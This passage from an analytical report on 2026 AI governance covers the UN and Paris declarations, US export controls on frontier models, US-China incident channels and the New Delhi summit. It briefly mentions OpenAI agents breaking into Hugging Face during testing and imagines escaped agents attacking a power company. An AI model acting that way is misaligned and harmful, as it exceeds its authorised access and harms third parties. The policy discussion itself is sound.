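On 22 September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026) reports that he justified this position by saying that AI would be bigger than the industrial revolution, that he would not stifle its growth, and that whoever mastered the technology first would win. He also said that the people now raising the alarm were the same ones who had predicted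 that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years.

The comparison with climate change is the weakest of these. Kovac points out that it misdescribes the climate, and a bad forecast about one danger is very weak evidence about a different one. It also poorly fits the people asking for restraint in 2026, who included the heads of companies that make their money from AI.

The argument about winning is more serious, and the race models described earlier support part of it. A leader that is much more cautious than its rival can lose the lead without making anyone safer. This is a reason not to slow down alone, but it doesn't count against an agreement that would also bind China. A government that fears Chinese progress might be expected to want such an agreement if it could check that China was complying.

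In the same speech, Trump acknowledged some risk from AI, calling it "actually amazing, but we have to be careful". This was milder than a social media post that followed Amodei's September essay. The post called the existential threat a "hoax" and named a "high IQ" president as the only safeguard AI needed. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, it also boasted of the administration's criminal and regulatory power over AI companies and singled out Amodei by name.

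Early in November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" which needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). By then Trump was no longer denying the danger, at least in public, but he did not explain how guardrails differed from robust regulation.

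### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The day before Trump's speech, a group of leaders had asked for something close to what Trump rejected. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, led the initiative. The signatories of the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) want AI to remain under human direction, and they address companies, governments and the United Nations in turn:

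- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should look into creating an international body that could write standards, make it possible to check compliance, and call governments together when a model's abilities pass certain thresholds.

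The number of supporters depends on the date and on whether one counts leaders or countries. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch. The 22 include two leaders from Finland and Ursula von der Leyen, who signed as president of the European Commission. Counts of 22 countries seem to come from confusing leaders with countries. By 25 September the official list had grown to 26 countries and the Commission, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026).

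More than half of the original signatory countries were European, but the signatories also included Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Kazakhstan, the United Arab Emirates, Canada and Australia. No Latin American country signed at the launch. Most of the large AI powers were also missing. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, listed the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as absent on 22 September. France joined the next day.

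Britain's absence again shows that it is hard to infer a country's position from whether it signed. *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026) described the pressure on the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, to sign. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham* reported that he instead told the General Assembly that Britain wanted to be an "honest broker" and would use its coming presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek agreement on global standards. As a would-be broker, he may have thought it unwise to sign a text that Washington was about to denounce.

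The Call binds nobody, so the American refusal does harm by making its demands harder to meet later, some much more than others. American companies can test their models before release and give outsiders access to them whether or not their president approves of the Call. Shared incident reporting would lose much of its value without American participation, because a large share of serious incidents will probably start at American developers, as both of the 2026 incidents described earlier did. Foreign governments would then learn of such incidents from the companies, the press or the EU's AI Office.

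Of the measures in the Call, an international institution would suffer most from the absence of the United States. For this measure, the refusal of the United States and China matters more than the support of 26 countries. Without the United States, the institution could still publish standards, but it could not verify anything inside an American laboratory. When an American model crossed a threshold, the meeting it convened would not include the government with authority over the developer. Without China, it would also have no access to the developers of the strongest open models.

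### The Paris Declaration

Seven weeks later, President Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers in Paris and by video. In the resulting Paris Declaration of 9 November, signatories made three commitments. They will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. They accept responsibility according to their role, which for developers means disclosing known risks and supporting independent evaluation. They will also share information about serious incidents and set up rapid alerts.

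The list of signatories changed overnight. An early list in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) had six governments and ten companies. The later list, which the Dutch government posted on Government.nl on 10 November, has nine of each. The governments are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The later list adds Japan but omits Sakana AI, a Japanese developer that was on the first list.

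The wording differs too. The Canadian version omits "verification" from the areas that need urgent results, while the French version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), includes it. The difference has little practical effect, because none of the commitments provides a way to check whether governments are keeping them.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration has no means of enforcement. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk. The text supports both criticisms, since it names no level of danger at which a company must stop and no penalty for a company that carries on. Developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them to decide when it is appropriate. On incidents, the signatories promise only to explore whether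 a cooperation mechanism would help.

In one stronger clause, developers commit to having mechanisms that can shut a model down "including during training and internal use". The Hugging Face intrusion began at that stage, which the EU's AI Act may not cover, so the declaration may go further than the law on this point. But the commitment covers only operations within the developer's control, so it would not help much once an agent was running on someone else's computers.

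Under the declaration, policymakers also recognise that the law should settle who is liable for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders". That would matter to victims like the volunteers who run DseWiki. But most such claims would be against American companies. If a company has no assets in the country where a foreign court rules against it, the judgment is worth little unless an American court enforces it.

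### What a company's promise is worth without its government

Four of the nine companies, Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft and OpenAI, are based in the United States. The US government did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. Google and Meta did not sign either. Germany and Italy are also not on the list, although two of the nine companies, Black Forest Labs and Domyn, are German and Italian respectively.

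American companies made a similar promise in Britain a few weeks later. LaCasse reported on 4 December, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had agreed to ten "Dumfries House Principles". Google had not joined the promise in Paris. The talks began after King Charles III invited developers to a meeting in Scotland, and Ditchley, a private foundation, drafted the text.

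Companies' safety promises are most useful where a company can provide the protection by itself. If OpenAI tests a model properly and holds it back when it fails, people in Bahrain and Bolivia are safer, and a US government signature would not add to that protection. The British AI Security Institute already tests American models by agreement with the developers, without a treaty.

Voluntary safety promises become less reliable when they are expensive to keep. At Seoul in 2024, 16 companies made voluntary safety commitments, in a process the US government of the day supported. In March 2025 Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public weeks before it published a detailed safety report. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. Nobody had the authority to settle the dispute, and Google faced no penalty beyond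 some bad publicity. Company promises like these have no law behind them, and a government's signature on a declaration adds little force.

The US federal government has declined to back company promises with law, but other authorities can provide some enforcement. The AI Office can enforce the EU's rules on any developer that sells in the EU. California's 2025 law on frontier models requires large developers to follow the safety plans they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In December 2025, Trump tried to weaken state enforcement by ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

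A law would also cover companies that make no voluntary promise. Suppose five developers each have a 10 per cent chance of causing a serious accident in a given year, and keeping the promise halves that chance. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. It falls to 34 per cent if two developers sign and keep the promise, and to 23 per cent if a law has the same effect on all five. The voluntary promise is well worth having, but it achieves less than half the reduction that the law would, and the developers who sign may well be those who were already the most careful.

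The US government can stop an American company from keeping a promise to foreigners, whatever was signed in Paris. If officials treat a model as a controlled export, the company may need a licence before it can show the model to evaluators in London or Oslo. They could also ask the company to keep an incident quiet on national security grounds. This is partly speculation, but the administration showed in June that it was willing to decide who could use an American model.

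### The measures of June 2026

An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the US government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. Then, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published in Lawfare, which covers national security law, recounts these events and describes them as a de facto licensing system.

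The US government, which would denounce international control in September, had therefore already taken two frontier models off the market, something none of the declarations' signatories had attempted. It had also set up a form of pre-release testing, which partly meets the Call's first request. The Call specifies transparent protocols and independent evaluators, whereas the American framework gives access to the government itself. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about how the framework worked, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

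The immediate effect was that users abroad lost access to the two models for 19 days. For most customers this was probably an inconvenience, because Anthropic's older models and its competitors' products were still available. Organisations that wanted the strongest available model to find flaws in their own software lost more. AISI estimates that defenders have four to seven months before open models catch up in hacking ability, and 19 days is between 9 and 16 per cent of that time. This is an upper limit on what defenders lost, because attackers lost access to the same models and defenders could still use others.

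Foreign customers also learned that an American official could cut them off at short notice, and that their own governments had no part in the decision. A hospital or ministry that relies on an American model now has to plan for this. Foreign governments therefore have a practical reason to want open models or models of their own, even if they agree that the two models needed more work. This may have weakened restraint elsewhere, although there is no evidence yet that any government changed its policy because of the episode.

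It is unclear whether people abroad gained any safety in return. If the models had a dangerous flaw and the delay gave Anthropic time to fix it, everyone benefited, since the same models go to users in every country. If officials mainly wanted to keep a powerful tool from foreigners, the benefit went mostly to the United States. A published account of the tests would let other governments determine which was the case and might save them from repeating the tests.

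The June measures provide the best argument for the American position. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, and both kept building more powerful models as fast as they could. One export-control decision in Washington had more effect on the release of frontier models than three years of declarations. A supporter of Trump could argue that the US government is already watching the developers and has real power over them, and that an international body would only slow it down.

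That argument is persuasive up to a point, but it leaves every other country relying on American officials to protect foreign interests when these conflict with American ones. Officials might delay a model that threatens American networks and approve one whose risks fall mostly elsewhere. They can also reverse their policy without telling anyone. Even a weak international standard would give other governments something to hold American officials to.

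### The network of testing institutes

Technical cooperation has survived the political dispute better than one might expect. In Seoul in May 2024, the United States and other governments agreed to link their national institutes for testing AI. According to the UK government, they would share information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks, and monitor "AI harms and safety incidents". The United States chaired the first full meeting in San Francisco that November.

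In June 2025, the Trump administration kept the US AI Safety Institute but changed its emphasis, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Six months later, the international network of AI safety institutes also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The United States was still a member then, but it is unclear how much CAISI has contributed to the network during 2026, so US membership may now mean less than it did.

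The Paris Declaration names this network as a way to make test results comparable between countries. If CAISI still takes part, the United States is helping to carry out part of a declaration it would not sign. It would have reason to do so, because measuring what a model can do commits nobody to a rule, and American companies gain if one set of tests satisfies several governments.

Other members can carry on without the United States to some extent. On 12 November Britain and Norway said in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that they would share good practice in testing and knowledge about the risks of advanced models. Like the declarations, the statement creates no legal obligations. Testing methods are largely a best-shot good, because one institute can develop a good test and everyone else can use it. Access to the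 models is harder to replace, because testing requires it and, for most frontier models, it depends on an American company and on the US government not objecting.

### The risk, the remedy or the forum

Trump's use of the word "hoax" gives some support to the view that the United States disputes the risk itself. But officials who believed the danger was imaginary would have had no reason to ask for models 30 days early or to pull two of them from the market. They seem to take some risks much more seriously than others. Export controls are meant to keep technology away from foreign rivals and criminals, so the June action fits a fear of misuse. It gives little evidence of whether the administration worries that people could lose control of AI, which was the main concern of the Call.

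The administration opposes "robust regulation", meaning general rules that would bind it as well as the companies, yet it intervened more forcefully than governments that favour such rules. It appears to want discretion. It asks for access, makes requests and occasionally issues an order, without giving its reasons. This makes it an unreliable partner for a shared safety measure, because other governments can't plan around a power that it may or may not use.

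The objection to the forum is the most consistent of the three. Trump rejected an international scheme in September, and the milder remarks in November did not reverse that. The administration has been willing to discuss guardrails directly with Beijing and to send Bessent to a meeting whose declaration it didn't sign. So the United States accepts part of the risk, prefers its own remedy, and refuses to give an international body authority over American companies.

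If this reading is right, more evidence of danger would probably not persuade the United States to join the kind of institution the Call proposes, but it might well lead to more orders like the one in June. Governments that want American cooperation would do better to ask for measures that leave the decision to the United States, such as comparable tests, early warning of incidents, and a published summary of CAISI's findings.

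On 30 November, in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham urged countries to rally behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against loss of control, but that it needs the United States and China on board. A limit on what developers may train would need both countries, since most of the developers it would have to restrain are there. But Chatham House's view is too pessimistic about shared tests and warnings, because other countries can build much of that system and leave room for the United States to join.

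## Talks between the United States and China on AI risk

The United States and China, whose consent a limit on AI training would need most, spent much of 2026 talking to each other about AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites the UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. A limit that both countries kept would cover about 90 per cent of that computing power, even if other governments objected. The two countries are rivals with different political systems, so their talks are a fair test of whether countries can agree on a safety measure without sharing values.

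### What China says it wants

China set out its position in October 2023, when President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative. In it, China asks governments to give development and security equal weight, and developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control. China also says that every country, whatever its size or political system, should have an equal right to develop AI. It opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' progress, a complaint aimed largely at American limits on chip sales, and supports creating an international AI institution through the United Nations. China's July 2025 action plan again gave the UN the main role.

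At their November 2026 meeting, Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

This position is compatible with serious concern about catastrophe, but it does not show how much development China would give up to avoid one. The term "human control" also does not specify which humans. That ambiguity matters a great deal for the risk that a government uses AI to concentrate power, because an AI system that obeys such a government perfectly is under human control. It hardly matters for the risk that AI escapes everyone's control, since the Chinese Communist Party would lose power along with everyone else.

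### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China is also building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and Xi promoted it that autumn at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it. Asia Times reports that China has 28 partners, mainly from the Global South, which matches if the 29 include China. Pakistan is a founding member. Roytburg notes that no major Western democracy joined.

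Roytburg describes the signing as a launch, but in August Tanner and colleagues still called the organisation "proposed", with a tentative headquarters in Shanghai. A signed agreement is progress, but a new international body usually also needs ratifications, a budget and staff before it can do much.

Chinese officials present the organisation as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation, and it attracts poorer countries by offering access to AI. It could eventually spread common tests or collect incident reports. It can do little to restrain the most dangerous training, because the United States is not a member and China can restrain its own companies without it. It is also somewhat at odds with China's support for a central UN role, and Tanner and colleagues see it as part of an alternative structure for governing AI.

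The United States also has a coalition, the Pax Silica initiative, which had 24 signatories by the end of June and aims to secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI infrastructure. Another 34 countries joined the United States that month in a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. The US and Chinese governments are competing for partners mainly by offering technology, and neither has made limits on dangerous models a condition of joining.

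### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, and both governments said afterwards that they wanted a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability". Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* compares their accounts and finds that they meant different things by it, with Washington promoting a set of deals and Beijing a doctrine. The same month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's article *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026). China's list of agreements from September does not include such a protocol.

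On 21 July Reuters reported that the United States and China were planning formal talks on AI. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators suspected that Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race, and predicted that it would tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway.

The talks began in New York in September, when Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called this the countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations. American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, but those talks had no second round. Bessent said the United States had proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security.

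Presidents Trump and Xi described their positions differently. On the morning of 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave "super intelligence" (SI), his administration's name for AI, "exactly where it is", and that China agreed. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, referring to the US Department of Justice. Hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

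Even so, the visit produced two agreements on AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists them as a regular AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing both in nearly identical words. The two countries' armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

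Bessent gave a fuller agenda at a gala in New York on 10 November. The dialogue would cover rapid warnings, human oversight and ways to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, as Chinese commentators had predicted. The restrictions included chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power.

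Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that both presidents thought humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

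### What exists in writing

| Subject | American side | Chinese side | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular AI dialogue | White House fact sheet | Official list of outcomes | Written by both |
| Channel for AI incidents | White House fact sheet | Official list of outcomes | Written by both, without details |
| Calling AI "super intelligence" | White House says both agreed | Official list uses "AI" throughout | Disputed in practice |
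| Leaving AI "exactly where it is" | Trump says China agrees | Xi calls for coordination on safety | Disputed |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks | Not in the official account | Only reported |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent's interview | Not in the official account | Only reported |

The White House's claim in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) shows that the two governments disagree about the name. This disagreement is trivial in itself, but governments that describe the same small agreement differently could easily differ about something important, such as what counts as an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It is also unclear whether the November exchange took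 place on time, because China's account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention it.

The military agreement is the vaguest. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major" military actions. The first version would forbid a ship's defences from shooting down an incoming missile automatically, as they have been able to do for decades. The second would allow that, but someone would have to define "major". On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

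Xi and President Joe Biden had made a narrower, firmer promise in Lima in November 2024. They affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put this in their written accounts. An agreement that is only spoken still has some value, since officials in both countries now know what their leaders are supposed to have said, but a later government could deny it without contradicting any document.

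### How the two countries' own rules compare

Talks between governments matter less if their domestic rules are already similar. The GCSP article, which first appeared in Forbes, argues that the major powers increasingly agree about catastrophic risks. Policymakers in very different political systems worry about the same four dangers:

- AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or nuclear command systems
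- help with biological or chemical weapons
- persuasion and manipulation on a very large scale
- highly autonomous systems that their operators cannot reliably control

GCSP calls the last of these the most debated. It finds the strongest practical agreement on testing models for dangerous abilities before release. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI wrote a policy that requires such tests, and the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, is moving toward the same requirement. For the United States, GCSP cites the June executive order that asks developers for up to 30 days' access to their models.

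That comparison is somewhat generous to the United States. Tanner and colleagues found that the same order does not directly mention testing, gives no purpose for the 30 days beyond deciding whether a model falls under the framework, and leaves the government's technical standards agency with only a consulting role. The US testing centre, CAISI, evaluates models under separate agreements with five developers, but it is unclear whether it will have any part in the new framework.

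China's binding rules, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and registration for chatbots that could influence public opinion. These checks deal mostly with what a chatbot may say, including about politics. Tests for weapons-related abilities come mainly from guidance and from laboratories' own policies.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for extreme risks before release | Voluntary | Mostly voluntary |
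| Compulsory national checks before release | None | Security assessment, largely of content |
| Reporting of serious incidents | State laws in California and New York | National rules |
| Recent use of export controls | Forced two models off the market in June | Proposed controls on 23 technologies in October |

American and Chinese officials can also use the same words for different fears. An American legislator worried about mass manipulation may be thinking of foreign interference in elections, while a Chinese censor may be thinking of criticism of the Party, so a shared test for manipulation would be hard to write. It would be much easier to agree on a test of whether a model can help someone culture a dangerous virus, because neither government has a political reason to want a different answer.

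GCSP suggests a common period of about 72 hours for reporting incidents, which New York's law already uses. The two countries' reports would still go to different places. American companies report to state governments that the federal administration has tried to restrain, so the federal government might learn of an incident later than California does. The American framework and China's registration rules also cover only models that companies offer to others. They leave out models that a company uses only for its own research, even though the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested.

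So the two countries agree to a fair extent about which risks to fear, but much less about who should check for them and what legal force the checks should have. They agree enough to compare test methods, but that is a poor basis for either to rely on the other's approval of a model.

### Why a warning is easier to agree on than a limit

Suppose AI agents from an American laboratory escape a test and break into a Chinese power company. Officials in Beijing can see that the attack comes from American computers but can't tell whether the US government ordered it. A call from Washington within a few hours could stop them from retaliating and help the power company limit the damage.

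If q is the reduction in the chance of retaliation that a warning brings, L is the harm retaliation would do to the United States, and k is the cost of admitting the accident, then warning Beijing is worthwhile whenever

qL > k.

This condition does not depend on whether China would do the same. A government that distrusts its rival may gain more from the call, because a suspicious rival is more likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

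A limit on training is different, because a country that keeps it may lose the race to one that cheats. Take the earlier example of two equally capable countries with an enmity of 0.5, and suppose both have promised to go slowly. Each puts the chance that the other is secretly racing at p. The risk of disaster is r if one country races and, to keep the example simple, ten percentage points higher if both do. The payoffs are then:

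| | The other keeps the promise | The other secretly races |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise | 0.75 | 0.5 × (1 − r) |
| Race | 1 − r | 0.75 × (0.9 − r) |

Weighting the columns by 1 − p and p gives the most suspicion at which keeping the promise still pays:

| Risk of disaster if one country races (r) | Keeping the promise pays if p is below |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0% |
| 30% | 33% |
| 35% | 53% |
| 40% | 67% |

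A government that puts the risk at 40 per cent will keep the promise even if it thinks the other government is slightly more likely than not to be cheating. If it puts the risk at 30 per cent, it will keep the promise only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other is not cheating. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but two governments that are both very worried about AI need less trust in each other than two that are only a little worried.

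A government's opinions can therefore affect what other governments do. When Trump calls the existential threat a hoax, Chinese officials have a reason to raise their estimate of p, and they may decide to race even if the United States has not changed its actions.

The promise to keep humans in military decisions is hard for outsiders to check, because they can't easily tell whether a person or a program approved a strike. But no government wants software to start a war on its behalf, so each country has some reason to keep the promise whatever the other does. That reason weakens if one side comes to believe the other's automated forces can act faster than people can respond.

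A warning channel depends partly on politics. China cancelled several military talks with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. China seems to treat such contacts partly as a reward for good relations, so they are least reliable when relations are bad, which is when the two countries need them most.

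The AI dialogue could suffer in the same way because it grew out of the trade talks, and the trade truce is due to expire in January. A government may also say nothing about an accident that reveals a secret ability or gives its rival an argument for new sanctions. Either consequence would raise k in the inequality above. Governments are therefore most likely to warn each other about large incidents that the other side would notice anyway.

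### Whether small agreements can grow

Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, argues that enforceable AI agreements are currently "politically untenable" for both countries. It says the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry through a treaty when it can regulate at home if it wants to, and that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Chatham House thinks lasting rules may come only after a crisis, once doing nothing has become worse than cooperating.

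The argument about China is the stronger of the two, although American companies would probably resist inspectors from Beijing just as firmly. The argument about the United States does not account for a treaty with verification, which could slow a Chinese company even though an American law cannot. Some draft treaties are meant to make that possible without requiring trust. Neither the dialogue nor the incident channel is enforceable, which is consistent with Chatham House's prediction.

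GCSP is more hopeful. It argues that states start with narrow, practical ways to reduce the risks of a new technology, almost never with a comprehensive regime, and that larger structures grow from these first steps, as in civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance. In September, Amodei urged the UN Security Council to follow a similar sequence, starting with the easiest agreements and moving to verification only after them. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms could make the US-China relationship more durable, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

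The nuclear record supports both hope and doubt about these talks. Despite trusting each other very little, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, agreed in 1971 to tell each other about nuclear accidents, and signed their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972. But the hotline followed the Cuban missile crisis, and the limits depended on satellites that let each country count the other's launchers. China does not yet have a comparable way to see what an American laboratory is training.

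Accident reporting has a similar history. In April 1986 the Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the explosion at Chernobyl until workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. Five months after the accident, governments adopted a convention requiring early notice of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. The convention was a narrow measure of the kind GCSP recommends, and it came after a disaster, as Chatham House would expect.

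Bessent was already describing a joint AI protocol in May, two months before the Hugging Face intrusion, so the talks began without a disaster to prompt them. But the higher-stakes decisions of 2026, such as the new chip controls, moved away from cooperation. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but the value they see in AI for global competition makes it very hard "to take aggressive action together".

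Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They could name the officials who will answer the incident channel, define which events require a call, and rehearse a call. None of these steps would slow down either country's developers, and the rehearsal would let each government check whether the other answers.

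## Countries that put development first: India's summit and the UN process

Most countries have no frontier developers, so they have little to offer in a negotiation about limits on training. In 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models, those in China produced 35, and those in the rest of the world produced 13 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Governments outside the two leading countries tend to ask first who will be able to use AI, what it will cost and how it will affect jobs. In 2026 they pressed these questions at a summit in New Delhi and in two new bodies at the United Nations.

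### The New Delhi summit

The AI Impact Summit in February was the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley Park. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) notes that it was also the first in the Global South, a loose name for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. According to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), the earlier summits had emphasised frontier risks and guardrails, and India widened the agenda to economic growth, social inclusion and sustainability. This slightly overstates India's role, because the Paris summit of 2025 had already moved towards access and digital divides.

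The AI Impact Summit (2026) adopted a declaration on seven themes, including skills, energy efficiency and the use of AI in science. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, but "risk" and "safety" do not appear. In the passage closest to those subjects, headed "Secure and Trusted AI", the signatories recognise the importance of security, technical solutions and "industry-led voluntary measures". They also mention a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice, which could help a ministry that has no testing staff. The declaration does not address biological weapons, loss of control or AI agents.

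The published list of signatories has 87 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91. The list includes the United States, China, Russia, Britain, Iran and Israel. This was the first main text from these summits since Bletchley that both the United States and China signed, probably because it asked nothing of either country. We can therefore infer very little about a government's priorities from its signature. Seven of the nine governments that signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety in November had also endorsed the New Delhi text.

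Vaishnaw, India's IT minister, called the summit a "grand success" and said it had secured more than $250 billion in commitments to invest in infrastructure, according to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration*. Commitments are not spending, but the summit went well by India's own goals of attracting investment and widening access.

Safety researchers had other concerns. According to Digital Watch's summary, *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), Bengio told a panel of ministers and experts the day after the declaration that the main emerging risk was the rapid rise of AI agents that work for long periods, hold credentials, use the internet and interact with one another. Within five months, OpenAI's agents had done all of these things while breaking into Hugging Face.

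On the risks that concern Bengio, the declaration was a step back from Bletchley, where many of the same governments had acknowledged that catastrophic harm was possible. The practical loss was probably small, since neither declaration was binding. India might have persuaded both the United States and China to accept a sentence on reporting incidents, but the United States might also have refused to sign because of it.

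### How the UN bodies came about

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a resolution creating both the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members assess the evidence about AI and report every year. The Dialogue is a meeting where governments, companies and other groups discuss how to respond.

The consensus ended when the Assembly voted to appoint the panel's members on 12 February 2026, a week before the New Delhi declaration. The United States requested a recorded vote and called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The United Nations' meeting record, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, lists 117 votes in favour, 2 against (the United States and Paraguay) and 2 abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine).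 The other 72 members did not vote. Newsday reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

Few of the objections concerned how dangerous AI is. The American representative spoke of sovereignty and of technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. On the other side, Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, asked for their fair inclusion in governing AI. China wanted the panel to treat capacity-building (helping countries acquire skills, computing power and institutions) as a "core issue".

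The American vote did little damage to the panel. Two of its 40 members are Americans serving in a personal capacity, and it can review published evidence without any government's consent. The vote would matter more if the panel wanted unpublished test results, because even government experts mainly see the safety data that developers choose to share.

### What the first Dialogue produced

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. That was a change, because the UN's trade and development agency had counted 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, that took no part in the main discussions of AI governance. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

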